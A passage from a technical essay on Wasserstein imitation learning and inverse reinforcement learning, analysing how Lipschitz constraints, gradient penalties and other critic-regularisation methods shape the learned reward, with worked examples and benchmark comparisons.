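J is the return including the entropy bonus, and J* is its maximum. (The theorem applies to problems of fixed length. With discounting, the KL divergences at each step are summed with discounting.) The game therefore selects the reward whose soft-optimal policy best fits the expert by maximum likelihood. In the example, the divergence is 0.088 at g = 1 and would fall to zero at g = 2.197, so the steepest permitted slope is the best.

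A short argument shows that a binding constraint always leaves the policy too random. The optimal policy π* must do at least as well in the game as the expert's own policy, for which the Wasserstein term is zero:

−τH(π*) + k·W₁(π*, expert) ≤ −τH(π_expert)

Rearranging gives

H(π*) − H(π_expert) ≥ (k/τ) · W₁(π*, expert)

If the policy does not match the expert exactly, it has more entropy than the expert. The learned reward is too flat to produce the expert's behaviour, even though it reaches the maximum slope k somewhere. Petzka and colleagues prove that an optimal critic reaches its Lipschitz limit whenever the two distributions differ.

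With m actions the entropy is at most ln m, so the same inequality bounds the remaining Wasserstein distance by τ ln m / k. Raising k or lowering τ therefore brings the policy as close to the expert as desired. A narrow class of linear rewards gives no such guarantee. As Ho and Ermon point out, imitation fails if no reward in the class explains the expert's behavior well, and rescaling the features need not help.

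No finite k lets the policy match an expert who always chooses action 1. That would need an infinite reward gap, so the policy still chooses action 0 with probability 1/(1 + e^(k/τ)), or 27% at k = τ. The policy also can't match a finite set of demonstrations in a continuous action space, because each recorded action is a single point with no width. With one recorded action a₀ and no bounds on the action, the optimal reward is −k|a − a₀|, and the optimal policy is a Laplace distribution with a sharp peak at a₀ and a standard deviation of 1.41τ/k. Here the constraint smooths the policy and keeps it from memorising the data, but the width of the learned behaviour depends on k/τ, not on the expert.

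### Without an entropy bonus

At τ = 0 the zero reward always solves the game, as in the older methods. In the two-action example it is the only solution, because an expert who sometimes takes each action can be exactly optimal only if both actions have the same reward, so g must be 0. The game still recovers the expert's policy perfectly, since p = 0.9 is the unique minimiser of k|0.9 − p|, but the zero reward doesn't explain why the expert prefers action 1. If the expert always chose action 1, every g from 0 to k would be a solution.

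Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate a lemma that describes every reward for which the expert is exactly optimal. The reward must be pure potential shaping on actions that the expert takes with positive probability, and it may be lower by any amount on all other actions. How often the expert takes an action doesn't matter, so a 90 to 10 split between two actions carries no more information than a 50 to 50 split. When τ > 0, those frequencies determine the size of the gap between the actions.

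### What an exact match leaves in the critic

Once the policy matches the expert, the gap E_expert[r] − E_π[r] is zero for every r, so every k-Lipschitz function maximizes it. Retraining a critic from scratch against the finished policy would therefore return the function the network was initialized with.

At a saddle point, the policy must also be soft-optimal for the reward. In training, this condition takes effect through the policy's updates. If the critic is wrong, these updates move the policy away from the expert, and the resulting gap between them then corrects the critic. How well this correction works depends on the training schedule, as the two-action example shows at τ = 0.4 and k = 1.

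Suppose first that the critic takes small gradient steps and the policy becomes soft-optimal after each one. The slope g rises when the policy chooses action 1 less than 90% of the time and falls when the policy chooses it more often than that. g settles at 0.879, the correct value.

Suppose instead that the critic is trained to its optimum in every round, as an accurate estimate of the distance requires, while the policy takes small steps. The best slope is +1 when p is below 0.9 and −1 when p is above it, so p hovers around 0.9 and the critic switches between these slopes. The policy's steps up and down balance when g = +1 in about 94% of rounds and g = −1 in the rest, which again gives an average of 0.879. But any single saved critic is either somewhat too steep or ranks the two actions in the wrong order. So a correct distance in every round doesn't guarantee a correct final reward, and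 in this example training the critic more fully makes the saved reward worse. Averaging the critics over rounds would fix this.

If the game has several optimal rewards, averaging doesn't single one out, so the network's initial weights and the order of the data influence which one training produces.

Uniqueness theorems for critics from optimal transport offer little help here. *Quantitative Uniqueness of Kantorovich Potentials* (Ford, 2026) proves that the optimal critic is unique up to a constant when one distribution's support is connected by paths of finite length, and bounds how much optimal critics can differ when the support is nearly connected. *On the Uniqueness of Kantorovich Potentials* (Staudt, Hundrieser and Munk, 2022) gives conditions that also cover some disconnected supports. Neither result can hold without further conditions when the cost is plain distance. If both distributions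 are uniform on the same interval, for example, the support is connected but every 1-Lipschitz function is optimal. The theorems presumably rely on costs that are smooth where the two points coincide, such as squared distance.

Another way to get a unique critic is to add a preference among critics. For a problem with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, *On the Global Convergence of Imitation Learning* (2019) adds a strongly convex penalty on the cost parameters and obtains a unique saddle point. The uniqueness comes from the penalty rather than from the demonstrations.

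### Equivalent rewards with different slopes

For an expert who takes every action with positive probability, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) writes every compatible reward as a shaped version of the logarithm of the expert's policy. With the entropy weight included, the full set is

r(s,a) = τ log π_expert(a|s) + c(s) − γE[c(s′)]

where c can be any bounded function of the state. The Lipschitz constraint keeps the members of this set whose slope is at most k.

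A position on a line gives a simple case. The agent is at s, chooses a step a between −1 and 1, and lands at s + a. The expert's reward is 0.5s, so being further to the right pays more, and γ = 0.9. Adding the shaping term γh(s′) − h(s) with h(s) = 5s gives

0.5s + 0.9·5(s + a) − 5s = 4.5a

This second reward is higher for steps to the right and does not depend on the agent's position. (The line and h are both unbounded, but the cancellation works in the same way.) Both rewards have the same soft-optimal policy. Under a limit of k = 1, the game allows 0.5s but excludes 4.5a. The difference grows with the horizon, and at γ = 0.99 the action-only reward is 49.5a.

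Choosing h(s) = βs for other values of β gives a family of equivalent rewards, (0.5 − 0.1β)s + 0.9βa, and different rules select different members of this family.

| Rule | Reward selected |
|---|---|
| The reward may depend only on the state | 0.5s |
| Standing still earns zero in every state | 4.5a |
| Smallest slope within the family | 0.494s + 0.055a |
| Slope at most 1 | every member with β from −0.90 to 1.02 |

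The Lipschitz rule is the only one in the table that does not select a single reward. Its rewards range from 0.40s + 0.92a to 0.59s − 0.81a. The second penalizes the agent for every step to the right, but its soft-optimal policy still steps right exactly as often as the expert, because the reward for a better position outweighs the penalty.

The rule about standing still is an instance of what *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* calls a normalisation. The analyst fixes either the reward of a reference action, often "do nothing", or an average over actions, and a Bellman equation then determines c. Here the normalisation selects the reward that k = 1 excludes. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a least-squares criterion instead. Such rules also rest on assumptions about the reward, but these are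 explicit. A Lipschitz limit is usually imposed to make the distance finite, and its effect on the reward is a by-product.

### AIRL's best reward is often too steep

In unrestricted AIRL, the discriminator reaches its optimum at f = log π_expert. On the line with τ = 1, this f is 4.5a plus a constant, which a 1-Lipschitz network cannot represent.

For a continuous control policy the conflict is usually sharper. If the expert's action follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

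log π_expert(a|s) = −(a − μ)²/(2σ²) + constant

and its slope in the action is −(a − μ)/σ². With σ = 0.1, the slope has size 10 at one standard deviation from the mean and 20 at two. It keeps growing further out, so no finite limit admits the whole function. The slope in the state can be large too. If the mean action shifts by m for each unit of the state, the slope in that direction is m times as steep as the slope in the action.

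For such an expert, in a one-step problem with τ = 1 and unbounded actions, the optimal reward in the Wasserstein game with a Lipschitz limit of 1 is −|a − μ|. The optimal policy is a Laplace distribution with standard deviation 1.41, fourteen times the expert's. A Wasserstein method can compensate by lowering the entropy weight τ, but standard AIRL cannot because its formula fixes that weight at 1.

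The Lipschitz constraint is therefore hardest to satisfy when the expert is precise, because halving σ doubles the slope required of f at one standard deviation from the mean. Rescaling the actions only partly helps. If the critic receives a/σ instead of a, the required slope is 1 at one standard deviation but still exceeds 1 farther from the mean.

The choice of which function to constrain also matters, because Fu and colleagues build f from a candidate reward g and a potential h. On the line, the game's solution is g = 0.5s and h = 5s plus constants, which give f = 4.5a. A limit of 1 on f or h rules this solution out, while the same limit on g alone allows it. A Lipschitz constraint in AIRL is therefore better placed on g, unless there is separate reason to believe that the expert's advantages are small. The learned reward would then be smooth, but the discriminator's output may not be,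 and people often add the constraint to smooth that output.

### Is the final critic a valid reward?

Xiao and colleagues state that the function learned by WAIL "is a valid reward function after training", whereas GAIL's reward becomes constant and useless. The exact game supports part of this claim. If τ > 0 and some reward within the Lipschitz limit makes the expert soft-optimal, then the reward at the saddle point does too. A Wasserstein critic also need not become constant when the learner matches the expert perfectly.

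Nothing forces the critic to remain informative once the policy matches the expert. If the constraint binds, an agent trained on the saved reward reproduces the overly random policy, not the expert's. The claim also does not establish which of the equivalent rewards training has found. Xiao and colleagues tuned WAIL's regularisation factors, including the entropy weight, for the best imitation results, so the reward's scale would reflect that tuning even at a perfect saddle point.

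Xiao and colleagues' direct evidence is a plot of the learned reward for a simulated humanoid. They reduced the expert's 376 state variables and 17 action variables to a two-dimensional plane, evaluated the reward at points on it, and rescaled the values to between 0 and 1. WAIL's surface rises smoothly towards the expert's data, whereas GAIL's is nearly constant in places. This smoothness helps in training a policy, but it is weak evidence that the reward is valid, because a Lipschitz constraint makes any function smooth, including a wrong one. Xiao and colleagues did not compare the surface with the benchmark's true reward or train a new agent on the saved critic. They suggested that the reward could transfer to other tasks, but left this for future work.

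Before convergence there is a more basic problem. Petzka and colleagues construct an example, which they call Observation 4, where an optimal critic gives a generated point a higher value than a real one. A small version uses positions on a line. The expert spends half its time at 0 and half at 3, and the policy spends a quarter of its time at −1 and three quarters at 4. The cheapest plan moves the mass at −1 to 0, and the mass at 4 partly to 3 and partly to 0. Up to a constant, the optimal critic has these values:

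| Position | Who visits it | Critic's value |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | policy, 25% | −1 |
| 0 | expert, 50% | 0 |
| 3 | expert, 50% | −3 |
| 4 | policy, 75% | −4 |

The critic's average value is −1.5 for the expert and −3.25 for the policy. The gap of 1.75 equals the transport cost, so the critic is optimal, and its values at these four points are the only optimal ones up to an additive constant. Yet it assigns a higher value to the point −1, which the expert never visits, than to the point 3, where the expert spends half its time.

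These values are sensible directions for the current policy, which has too much mass on the right and needs to move some of it all the way to 0, but they are a misleading description of what the expert likes. A new agent that maximised this saved critic without an entropy bonus would stay at 0 and never go to 3. Petzka and colleagues remark that later updates may correct the ordering once the policy has less mass on the far side, and they do not consider it a major problem for training an image generator, which uses each critic only briefly. Inverse reinforcement learning keeps the last critic as the learned reward, including any errors that a later round would have corrected.

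### What the demonstrations leave open

Even a critic from a perfect saddle point inherits the ambiguity of inverse reinforcement learning itself. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out exactly how large it is for the standard models of an expert. A soft-optimal policy determines the reward up to two changes. One is potential shaping. The other moves reward between the possible next states while keeping each action's expected reward the same. (A critic that takes only the state and action as input cannot represent this second change, but the expert's true reward may still depend on the next state.)

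This ambiguity is harmless in the original environment, where Skalse and Abate prove that all the compatible rewards rank policies in the same order. If the expert is exactly optimal, its behaviour is still enough to find an optimal policy, but it doesn't determine how the other policies rank except in the smallest problems.

If the new environment's transition probabilities differ from the old one's in even one state, the compatible rewards include pairs that are as far apart as Skalse and Abate's distance measure allows. The same is true if the discount factor changes and actions have any effect on the next state. This holds however small the change is, because shaping terms can be arbitrarily large, and a large enough term that cancels exactly in the old environment leaves a large remainder in the new one.

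A Lipschitz constraint does limit the size of those terms, so it probably makes the worst case less severe. In the line example, suppose someone reverses the controls, so that a step a now moves the agent from s to s − a. An agent with the reward 0.5s relearns the controls and still goes right, but one with the reward 4.5a keeps choosing positive steps and goes left. Every member of the linear family with slope at most 1 sends the agent right, so here the constraint excludes the kind of reward that fails to transfer.

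If the expert's true reward were 4.5a, however, the same constraint would exclude it and admit only substitutes that send the agent the wrong way after the reversal. An expert might well care about the action itself, for example because turning a motor in one direction uses less energy. The limit favours rewards that vary gently with the critic's inputs, which is a reasonable guess for many tasks, but the demonstrations don't imply it.

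Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, criticise most existing methods for picking an arbitrary reward compatible with the data and treating it as the true one. They propose choosing the output with the smallest worst-case loss over all compatible rewards, and reporting that loss as a measure of how uninformative the data are for the intended use. When the output is itself a reward, the best choice under this rule may lie outside the compatible set.

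Applying their measure to the reversed controls shows what the constraint adds to what the data establish. If the linear family is unrestricted, no policy is safe, because going right loses under the reward 4.5a and going left loses under 0.5s. If the slope is limited to 1, going right is optimal for every remaining reward, and the worst-case loss is zero. That guarantee holds only if the true reward is within the limit, which the demonstrations can't verify because the expert behaves identically under both rewards.

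## How the gradient penalty enforces the constraint

An ordinary neural network has no built-in limit on its slope, so the training procedure has to impose one. The method used to do this also affects which reward is learned.

### Weight clipping

Arjovsky and colleagues limited the critic's slope by weight clipping. After every training step, they set any weight outside [−c, c] to the nearest endpoint, with c = 0.01. This bounds the slope, so the critic is k-Lipschitz for some k, but k depends on c and on the network's depth and width, and in practice it is unknown.

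In *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017) trained critics with clipped weights to their optimum on toy data sets, using the real data plus noise as the generated data. The critics learned very simple surfaces that missed the finer structure of the data, and most weights ended up at one end of the clipping interval or the other.

A theorem by Petzka and colleagues explains why weight clipping produces simple critics in networks of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. When weights are clipped to [−c, c], such a network reaches the steepest slope that clipping permits only if every weight after the first layer equals c, and each input coordinate has the same weight, c or −c, in every first-layer unit. The network then computes little more than a sum of its inputs, some with their signs flipped. An optimal critic always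 reaches its Lipschitz limit somewhere, so a clipped network can almost never represent it.

Clipping also makes deep critics hard to train. Gulrajani and colleagues trained a 12-layer critic with c at 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, and each time the training signal grew or shrank exponentially from layer to layer. It is hard to set c because its effect compounds across layers. For example, a layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs, all weights equal to c, can multiply a signal by 100c, so ten such layers can multiply it by 10¹⁰ at c = 0.1, by 1 at c = 0.01 and by 10⁻¹⁰ at c = 0.001.

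### The penalised loss, step by step

Gulrajani and colleagues left the weights free and instead charged the critic for its gradient, since the gradient norm of a 1-Lipschitz function never exceeds 1:

L = f(x) − f(y) + λ( ‖∇f(z)‖ − 1 )²

Here x is a sample from the policy, y is a sample from the expert, and z is a point interpolated between them. For state-action inputs, one critic update goes as follows.

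1. Draw a batch of policy pairs x and equally many expert pairs y. Each is a single vector, with the state's entries followed by the action's.
2. For each x and y, draw a random number ε between 0 and 1 and form z = εy + (1 − ε)x. This mixes states and actions in the same proportion.
3. Compute f(z) and differentiate it with respect to the entries of z, not the network's weights. The result has one slope for each state and action coordinate, and its norm is the square root of the sum of their squares.
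4. Compute L for each triple and average over the batch.
5. Differentiate the average with respect to the weights and take one step with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight.

After five such updates, the generator (in image generation) or the policy (in imitation) takes one step. This five-to-one schedule is less standard in imitation. In WAIL, for example, Xiao and colleagues take one reward step per policy step. Gulrajani and colleagues used λ = 10 in all their experiments.

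The point z may be impossible in the environment. For example, the midpoint between the one-hot actions (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (0.5, 0.5), which the agent cannot take. The penalty still constrains the network at such points.

Step 5 takes the derivative of a derivative, which adds computation and limits the choice of activation functions. Gulrajani and colleagues could not train critics with ELU, whose slope is continuous but not smooth. Replacing it with a smooth approximation fixed the problem. ReLU worked even though its slope is discontinuous.

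The critic also cannot use batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's output by its mean and spread over the batch. This makes f(z) depend on the other points in the batch, so the gradient at z alone no longer describes the function. Gulrajani and colleagues recommend layer normalisation instead, which uses only the activations for a single input. Batch normalisation is also unsuitable for a reward function because the same action in the same state would receive different rewards in different batches.

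The penalty made training much more reliable. Gulrajani and colleagues drew 200 random network designs and trained each on small images, once with the penalty and once as a standard classifier-based GAN. Judged by a moderate threshold for image quality, 147 designs succeeded only with the penalty, 42 succeeded both ways, 11 failed both ways, and none succeeded only as a standard GAN. This is strong evidence that networks train well with the penalty, but it doesn't test whether the critic measures the Wasserstein distance.

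### Why the target is 1

The Lipschitz constraint only requires a gradient norm of at most 1, but the penalty pushes the norm towards exactly 1. Gulrajani and colleagues justify this choice with a proposition about optimal critics.

Suppose the optimal transport plan moves mass from x to y. An optimal critic f then satisfies f(y) − f(x) = ‖y − x‖. Since f can rise by at most 1 per unit of distance, it must rise at a rate of exactly 1 along the whole straight line from x to y, because any slower stretch would make the total rise less than ‖y − x‖. The gradient therefore has a component of 1 along the line, and since its norm is at most 1, it is the unit vector pointing from x to y.

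The argument requires f to be differentiable on the line and x to differ from y. Where the plan leaves mass in place, x equals y, so the argument does not establish a slope of 1. Gulrajani and colleagues expect this case to be negligible when the two distributions barely overlap, as with images. That expectation does not carry over to a policy that already matches the expert in many states.

### Random pairs and kinks

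The proposition applies to points that the optimal transport plan pairs, but the algorithm pairs expert and policy samples at random. Petzka and colleagues object that an optimal critic's slope need not be 1 between randomly paired points. In a version of their example, the policy visits (0,0) and (0,1), and the expert visits (1,0) and (1,1). The optimal plan moves each policy point one unit to the right, and the critic that returns the first coordinate is optimal. On the diagonal from (0,0) to (1,1), this critic rises by 1 over a distance of 1.41, so its slope is only 0.71. No optimal critic has a slope of 1 along both diagonals.

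I think this objection is weaker than it looks, because the penalty measures slope in the steepest direction, not along the line. The critic in the example has gradient norm 1 everywhere and pays nothing. With a finite set of demonstrations, such a critic always exists. Take any optimal critic f* and define

f(z) = max over expert points y of { f*(y) − ‖z − y‖ }

This surface consists of cones with their tips at demonstrations, and its gradient norm is 1 at almost every point. It equals f* at the expert's points and is never above f* at the policy's points, so the gap between its average expert and policy values is at least as large as the gap for f*.

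The two-sided penalty is therefore zero for some optimal critics, but it favours these cones over flatter critics with the same gap. When a cone is used as the reward, the reward falls by 1 for each unit of distance from the demonstration in every direction, including directions irrelevant to the task.

Petzka and colleagues also object that optimal critics have kinks. In their example of a bell curve against a mixture of two bell curves, the optimal critic is −|x|, whose slope jumps from 1 to −1 at 0, the expert's most common position. A smooth network's slope must pass through 0 there, which increases the two-sided penalty. If the slope changes at a constant rate over an interval of width 0.2, the penalty at λ = 10 is about 0.26, while the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is only 0.37.

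A ReLU network can represent −|x| exactly and so avoid this penalty, but a network of smooth tanh units, such as WAIL's critic, cannot. Kinks are also likely to be common in imitation learning. Petzka and colleagues show that every optimal critic has a kink at any point that the transport plan connects to others in two different directions. A single demonstration surrounded by scattered policy samples is usually such a point.

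### The one-sided penalty

Petzka and colleagues propose charging only for slopes above the limit:

λ( max(0, ‖∇f(z)‖ − 1) )²

At λ = 10, the one-sided and two-sided penalties are both 0.9 for a gradient norm of 1.3. For a norm of 0.7, the two-sided penalty is still 0.9, but the one-sided penalty is zero.

The one-sided version is also convex in f, as Milne and Nachman (2021), in *Wasserstein GANs with Gradient Penalty Compute Congested Transport*, point out. The two-sided version is not. On a line, the functions x and −x both have slope 1 and pay nothing, but their average is flat and pays the full λ. (With neural networks, neither loss is convex in the weights.)

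Gulrajani and colleagues compared the two penalties on 174 network designs. They report that the two-sided penalty had a higher image score in 100 trials and the one-sided penalty in 77, although these counts total three more than the number of designs. The difference was not statistically significant. Petzka and colleagues found the one-sided penalty more stable, especially at large λ.

### How far a finite penalty lets the slope go

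On a line, the penalised critic has an exact solution. Let Δ(x) be the share of the policy's mass at or below x minus the share of the expert's. Its size |Δ(x)| is the net mass that has to cross x. Integration by parts turns the gap into

E_expert[f] − E_π[f] = ∫ f′(x) Δ(x) dx

If the interpolated points have density q(x), the critic maximises

∫ { f′(x) Δ(x) − λq(x)( |f′(x)| − 1 )² } dx

On a line, every choice of slopes belongs to some function, so the best slope can be found separately at each x. It has the same sign as Δ. Setting the derivative with respect to its size to zero gives |Δ| = 2λq(|f′| − 1), and therefore

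|f′(x)| = 1 + |Δ(x)| / (2λq(x))

Where Δ is not zero, the one-sided penalty gives the same best slope as the two-sided penalty, because that slope is steeper than 1. The critic therefore exceeds the limit there at any finite λ. Exceeding it by a small amount e increases the gap by |Δ|e but adds only λqe² to the penalty, so a small enough violation always improves the objective. Where Δ = 0, the two-sided penalty is lowest at slopes of 1 and −1, while the one-sided penalty is zero for every slope from −1 to 1.

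In the earlier example, the expert is at 0 and the policy is at θ. The interpolated points are spread evenly between them, so their density is q = 1/θ and the critic's slope is 1 + θ/(2λ), which increases with θ. WAIL's penalty on pairs of samples instead gives an average slope of 1 + 2ε/θ, which falls towards 1 as θ increases.

| Distance θ | Slope with gradient penalty, λ = 10 | Slope with WAIL's penalty, ε = 0.05 |
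|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0005 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 1.005 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.01 |

The gradient penalty is least accurate when the policy is far from the expert. For a method that keeps the last critic as its reward, this is better than being least accurate when the policy is close to the expert.

On a line, the slope exceeds 1 by at most D/(2λ) if no policy sample is further than D from any expert sample. At least a share |Δ(x)| of random pairs have one sample on each side of x, and each pair spreads its interpolated points over a length of at most D, so the density q of interpolated points at x is at least |Δ(x)|/D. The bound depends on units, since measuring in decimetres instead of metres makes D ten times as large.

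A similar calculation works in any number of dimensions. Take an optimal critic with gradient norm 1 at the interpolated points and multiply it by m. The gap becomes mW₁ and the penalty λ(m − 1)², so the best multiple is

m = 1 + W₁/(2λ)

and the penalised objective is W₁ + W₁²/(4λ), which is above the true distance. Other critics may do better still. Milne and Nachman prove a bound of this form for the one-sided penalty, under mild conditions on the two distributions. The penalised optimum is larger than W₁ for every finite λ, and the error shrinks no faster than 1/λ.

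They also show that the penalised critic instead computes the cost of congested transport. In ordinary transport, the cost of a route doesn't depend on how much other mass uses it. In congested transport, each additional unit of mass through a crowded place costs more, as on a busy road. The density of interpolated points acts like a local speed limit, so the same traffic costs less where the points are denser.

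The gradient norm is again 1 plus a term proportional to the traffic divided by that density. An exact critic's gradient gives only the direction in which mass should move, but the penalised critic's gradient also depends on how much mass moves. Milne and Nachman suggest that this may help image generators. However, it distorts a reward function, because the reward is steeper where the current policy's excess mass must cross, regardless of what the expert cares about there.

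### Away from the sampled lines

On a line, the interpolated points cover the whole stretch between expert and policy. In higher dimensions, they cover very little. Suppose the expert is at (0,0), the policy is at (1,0), and the critic is

f(x₁,x₂) = −x₁ + 50x₂²

All interpolated points have x₂ = 0, where the gradient is (−1, 0), so this critic has the same loss as −x₁. But at (1, 0.2) its value is −1 + 2 = 1, which is higher than the 0 it assigns to the expert's point. A policy that explores slightly in the x₂ direction would find this higher reward and move away from the expert. The critic would learn to lower its values at these new points only after the policy had reached them and they appeared in the next batches.

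A trained network would probably not produce this particular bump, since the loss doesn't reward it, but the loss doesn't prevent it either. A reinforcement-learning policy explores by adding noise to every action dimension, and because the simulated humanoid's critic has 393 inputs, most of that noise leads away from any sampled line. The problem is worse for a new agent trained on the saved critic, because it may start in places that the last policy had long stopped visiting.

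None of this affects the distance. *Training Wasserstein GANs without gradient penalties* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2021) proves that the maximum gap still equals W₁ if the slope limit applies only between policy points and expert points. A transport plan moves mass only between such points, so the rest of the space doesn't affect the result. The critic with the bump satisfies this weaker condition and gives the exact distance, even though its reward misdirects the policy.

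### Other ways to limit the slope

Spectral normalisation builds the limit into the network. It divides each layer's weight matrix by its largest singular value, which is the greatest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Neither the layers nor the ReLU units can then stretch distances, so a fully connected critic is 1-Lipschitz at every input, including those no policy has visited. The drawback is that the critic's slope is often well below 1. If one layer preserves a direction that the next layer strongly shrinks, the combined slope in that direction is small. A refinement keeps all singular values of each matrix equal to 1 and replaces ReLU with units that sort their inputs. Such networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function, according to *Kantorovich Strikes Back! Wasserstein GANs are not Optimal Transport?* (Korotin, Kolesov and Burnaev, 2022).

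WAIL's pairwise penalty compares the critic's values at actual samples, so it needs no interpolated points or second derivatives. It limits the critic's average slope between a policy sample and an expert sample, but the critic may be much steeper along part of the line between them. Xiao and colleagues chose the squared penalty over an exponential one because it was more stable and less sensitive to its settings. Petzka and colleagues tried two similar penalties for image generation. Both worked on toy data, but training was very unstable on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs.

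It is also possible to do without a penalty. If f takes certain values at the expert points in a batch, a 1-Lipschitz function can't fall below a certain floor at each policy point x:

floor(x) = max over expert points y in the batch of { f(y) − ‖x − y‖ }

The c-transform method replaces f(x) with this floor when it computes the gap, so the limit holds automatically within the batch. Kwon and colleagues use the floor only as a test. If the gap computed from the floors is smaller than the ordinary gap, f must be below its floor at some policy point. The critic then takes a training step on the gap computed from the floors, which lowers f at the expert points that cause the violation. They run the same test with a ceiling at each expert point. If both tests pass, the critic takes an ordinary step. On two-dimensional Gaussian mixtures, their method converged faster than the gradient penalty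 at λ = 1 or λ = 10, and it kept the slope near 1 even with batches of 8.

### Tests with known answers

Korotin and colleagues built a benchmark to measure how accurate these methods are in high dimensions. They start with a known 1-Lipschitz function made of cones and a distribution of points, then move each point along the function's line of steepest slope. The resulting transport plan is optimal and the chosen function is an optimal critic, so both the distance and the critic's gradient are known in advance.

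The benchmark includes distributions in 2 to 128 dimensions and image distributions. The table gives results for images of faces, with 12,288 dimensions and 16 cones. The cosine is 1 if the learned gradient points in the same direction as the true gradient and 0 if the two directions are unrelated. The last column gives the average squared error of the learned gradient, where the true gradient has norm 1.

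| Method | Estimated distance (true: 29.78) | Gradient cosine | Gradient error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight clipping | far above 100 | 0.48 | far above 10 |
| Two-sided gradient penalty, λ = 10 | 64.38 | 0.92 | 2.12 |
| One-sided gradient penalty, λ = 10 | 66.01 | 0.92 | 2.33 |
| Spectral normalisation | 78.77 | 0.42 | 28.93 |
| Pairwise squared penalty, two networks | 3.15 | 0.11 | 3.79 |
| c-transform on batches | 2.60 | 0.14 | 2.10 |
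| Kwon and colleagues' method | 51.05 | 0.01 | far above 10 |
| Extra network that learns the transport map | 41.24 | 0.92 | 0.16 |
| Exact transport between 4,096 samples | 53.54 | 0.25 | 1.43 |

Korotin and colleagues conclude that none of these methods reliably estimates the distance, but that several recover the gradient's direction well enough to help minimise the distance. Using a network to learn the transport map gives the most accurate gradient here, but it adds a third network to the adversarial game, which makes training slower and harder.

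Spectral normalisation's estimate exceeds the true distance, which a 1-Lipschitz critic's gap cannot do, apart from sampling error. The likely cause is the image network's convolutions, which apply the same small weight matrix at many positions and can stretch an input more than that matrix does alone. Fully connected critics, which are common in imitation, don't have this problem. The pairwise penalty's poor result may not carry over to WAIL either, since the tested version uses two separate functions and WAIL uses one.

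If the gradient penalty's only error were one of scale, the estimate would be W₁ times the factor 1 + W₁/(2λ) derived above. At λ = 10, this formula comes close to all four image results for the two-sided penalty.

| Images | True distance | Reported estimate | Predicted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs, 1 cone | 29.66 | 66.25 | 73.6 |
| Small photographs, 16 cones | 18.82 | 36.16 | 36.5 |
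| Faces, 1 cone | 58.24 | 212.07 | 227.8 |
| Faces, 16 cones | 29.78 | 64.38 | 74.1 |

Inverting the formula corrects the four estimates to 27.7, 18.7, 55.9 and 27.3, each within 9% of the true distance. So on these images, the critic is roughly the right function multiplied by a number between 2 and 4. Four pairs with one run each are weak evidence for a general correction, but the results suggest that the finite penalty, rather than a failure of training, causes most of the error.

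When the critic is used as a reward, this error has the same effect as dividing the entropy weight τ by the same factor. The factor falls towards 1 as the policy approaches the expert, so the balance between reward and randomness drifts during training even if τ stays fixed.

Errors of direction are more serious because rescaling cannot remove them. In 128 dimensions, the two-sided penalty's cosine is 0.92 with 4 cones but 0.56 with 256, an angle of about 56 degrees. Spectral normalisation's cosine falls from 0.37 to 0.09. Many robot-control tasks have inputs of roughly this size, though their optimal critics may be simpler than 256 random cones. The benchmark is also easier in one respect than imitation, where the policy keeps changing. Its two distributions stay fixed while the gradient-penalty critic trains for 40,000 steps, or 20,000 on images.

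### Accurate distances and poor copies

No constraint on the critic's slope removes the error caused by limited data. Mallasto, Montúfar and Gerolin (2019), in *How Well Do WGANs Estimate the Wasserstein Metric?*, note that the error of a distance computed from N samples shrinks like N^(−1/d) in d dimensions. In 10 dimensions, halving the error takes about a thousand times as many samples. Gulrajani and colleagues saw a related problem when they trained on only 1,000 images of handwritten digits. The critic's gap on those images diverged from its gap on new ones, under both clipping and the gradient penalty. A few expert trajectories can contain even less information than those 1,000 images.

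Mallasto and colleagues found that the c-transform estimated the exact distance between subsets of a data set more accurately than clipping or the gradient penalty did. Its poor result on the faces benchmark doesn't necessarily contradict this, because that benchmark uses the distance between the full distributions.

The method that estimated the Wasserstein distance more accurately did not produce the best images, and *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)* (2021) reports the same for faces. The c-transform matched the distance between batches very closely but produced blurry faces, while the gradient penalty estimated it poorly but produced realistic ones.

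Kwon and colleagues give a reason that applies equally to imitation. Suppose the expert steers to +1 with probability 0.6 and to −1 with probability 0.4, and each batch contains one expert action and one policy action. The exact distance within a batch is either 0 or 2. This distance averages 0.96 for a policy that copies the expert's probabilities, but 0.8 for one that always steers to +1, so minimising it trains the policy to stop steering to −1. Larger batches reduce this bias. A critic that stays the same from batch to batch avoids it, because its average gap over many batches equals its gap on the full distributions.

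## When the penalty is too weak or too strong

The penalty weight λ controls how strongly training penalizes a steep critic. Its effect is easiest to see in the two-action example, where the expert chooses action 1 with probability 0.9 and the critic r(a) = g·a has one learned parameter, the reward gap g.

### The reward's scale during training

With the two-sided penalty, the critic maximises

g(0.9 − p) − λ(|g| − 1)²

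where p is the policy's probability of action 1. While p is below 0.9, the best gap is

g = 1 + (0.9 − p)/(2λ)

For a policy that starts at p = 0.5, this is 1.02 at λ = 10 and 21 at λ = 0.01. The one-sided penalty gives the same values.

The true Wasserstein distance at this point is 0.4. The critic's estimate, g(0.9 − p), is 0.408 with the strong penalty and 8.4 with the weak one. Dividing each estimate by the critic's slope gives 0.4, so in this example the estimates are wrong only in scale. Both critics rank the two actions correctly.

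The scale changes as the policy improves. With τ = 1 and a policy that moves in small steps, the gap falls from 21 to 1.99 at λ = 0.01, but only from 1.02 to 1.01 at λ = 10. The weak penalty therefore has the same effect as raising the entropy weight tenfold over the course of training.

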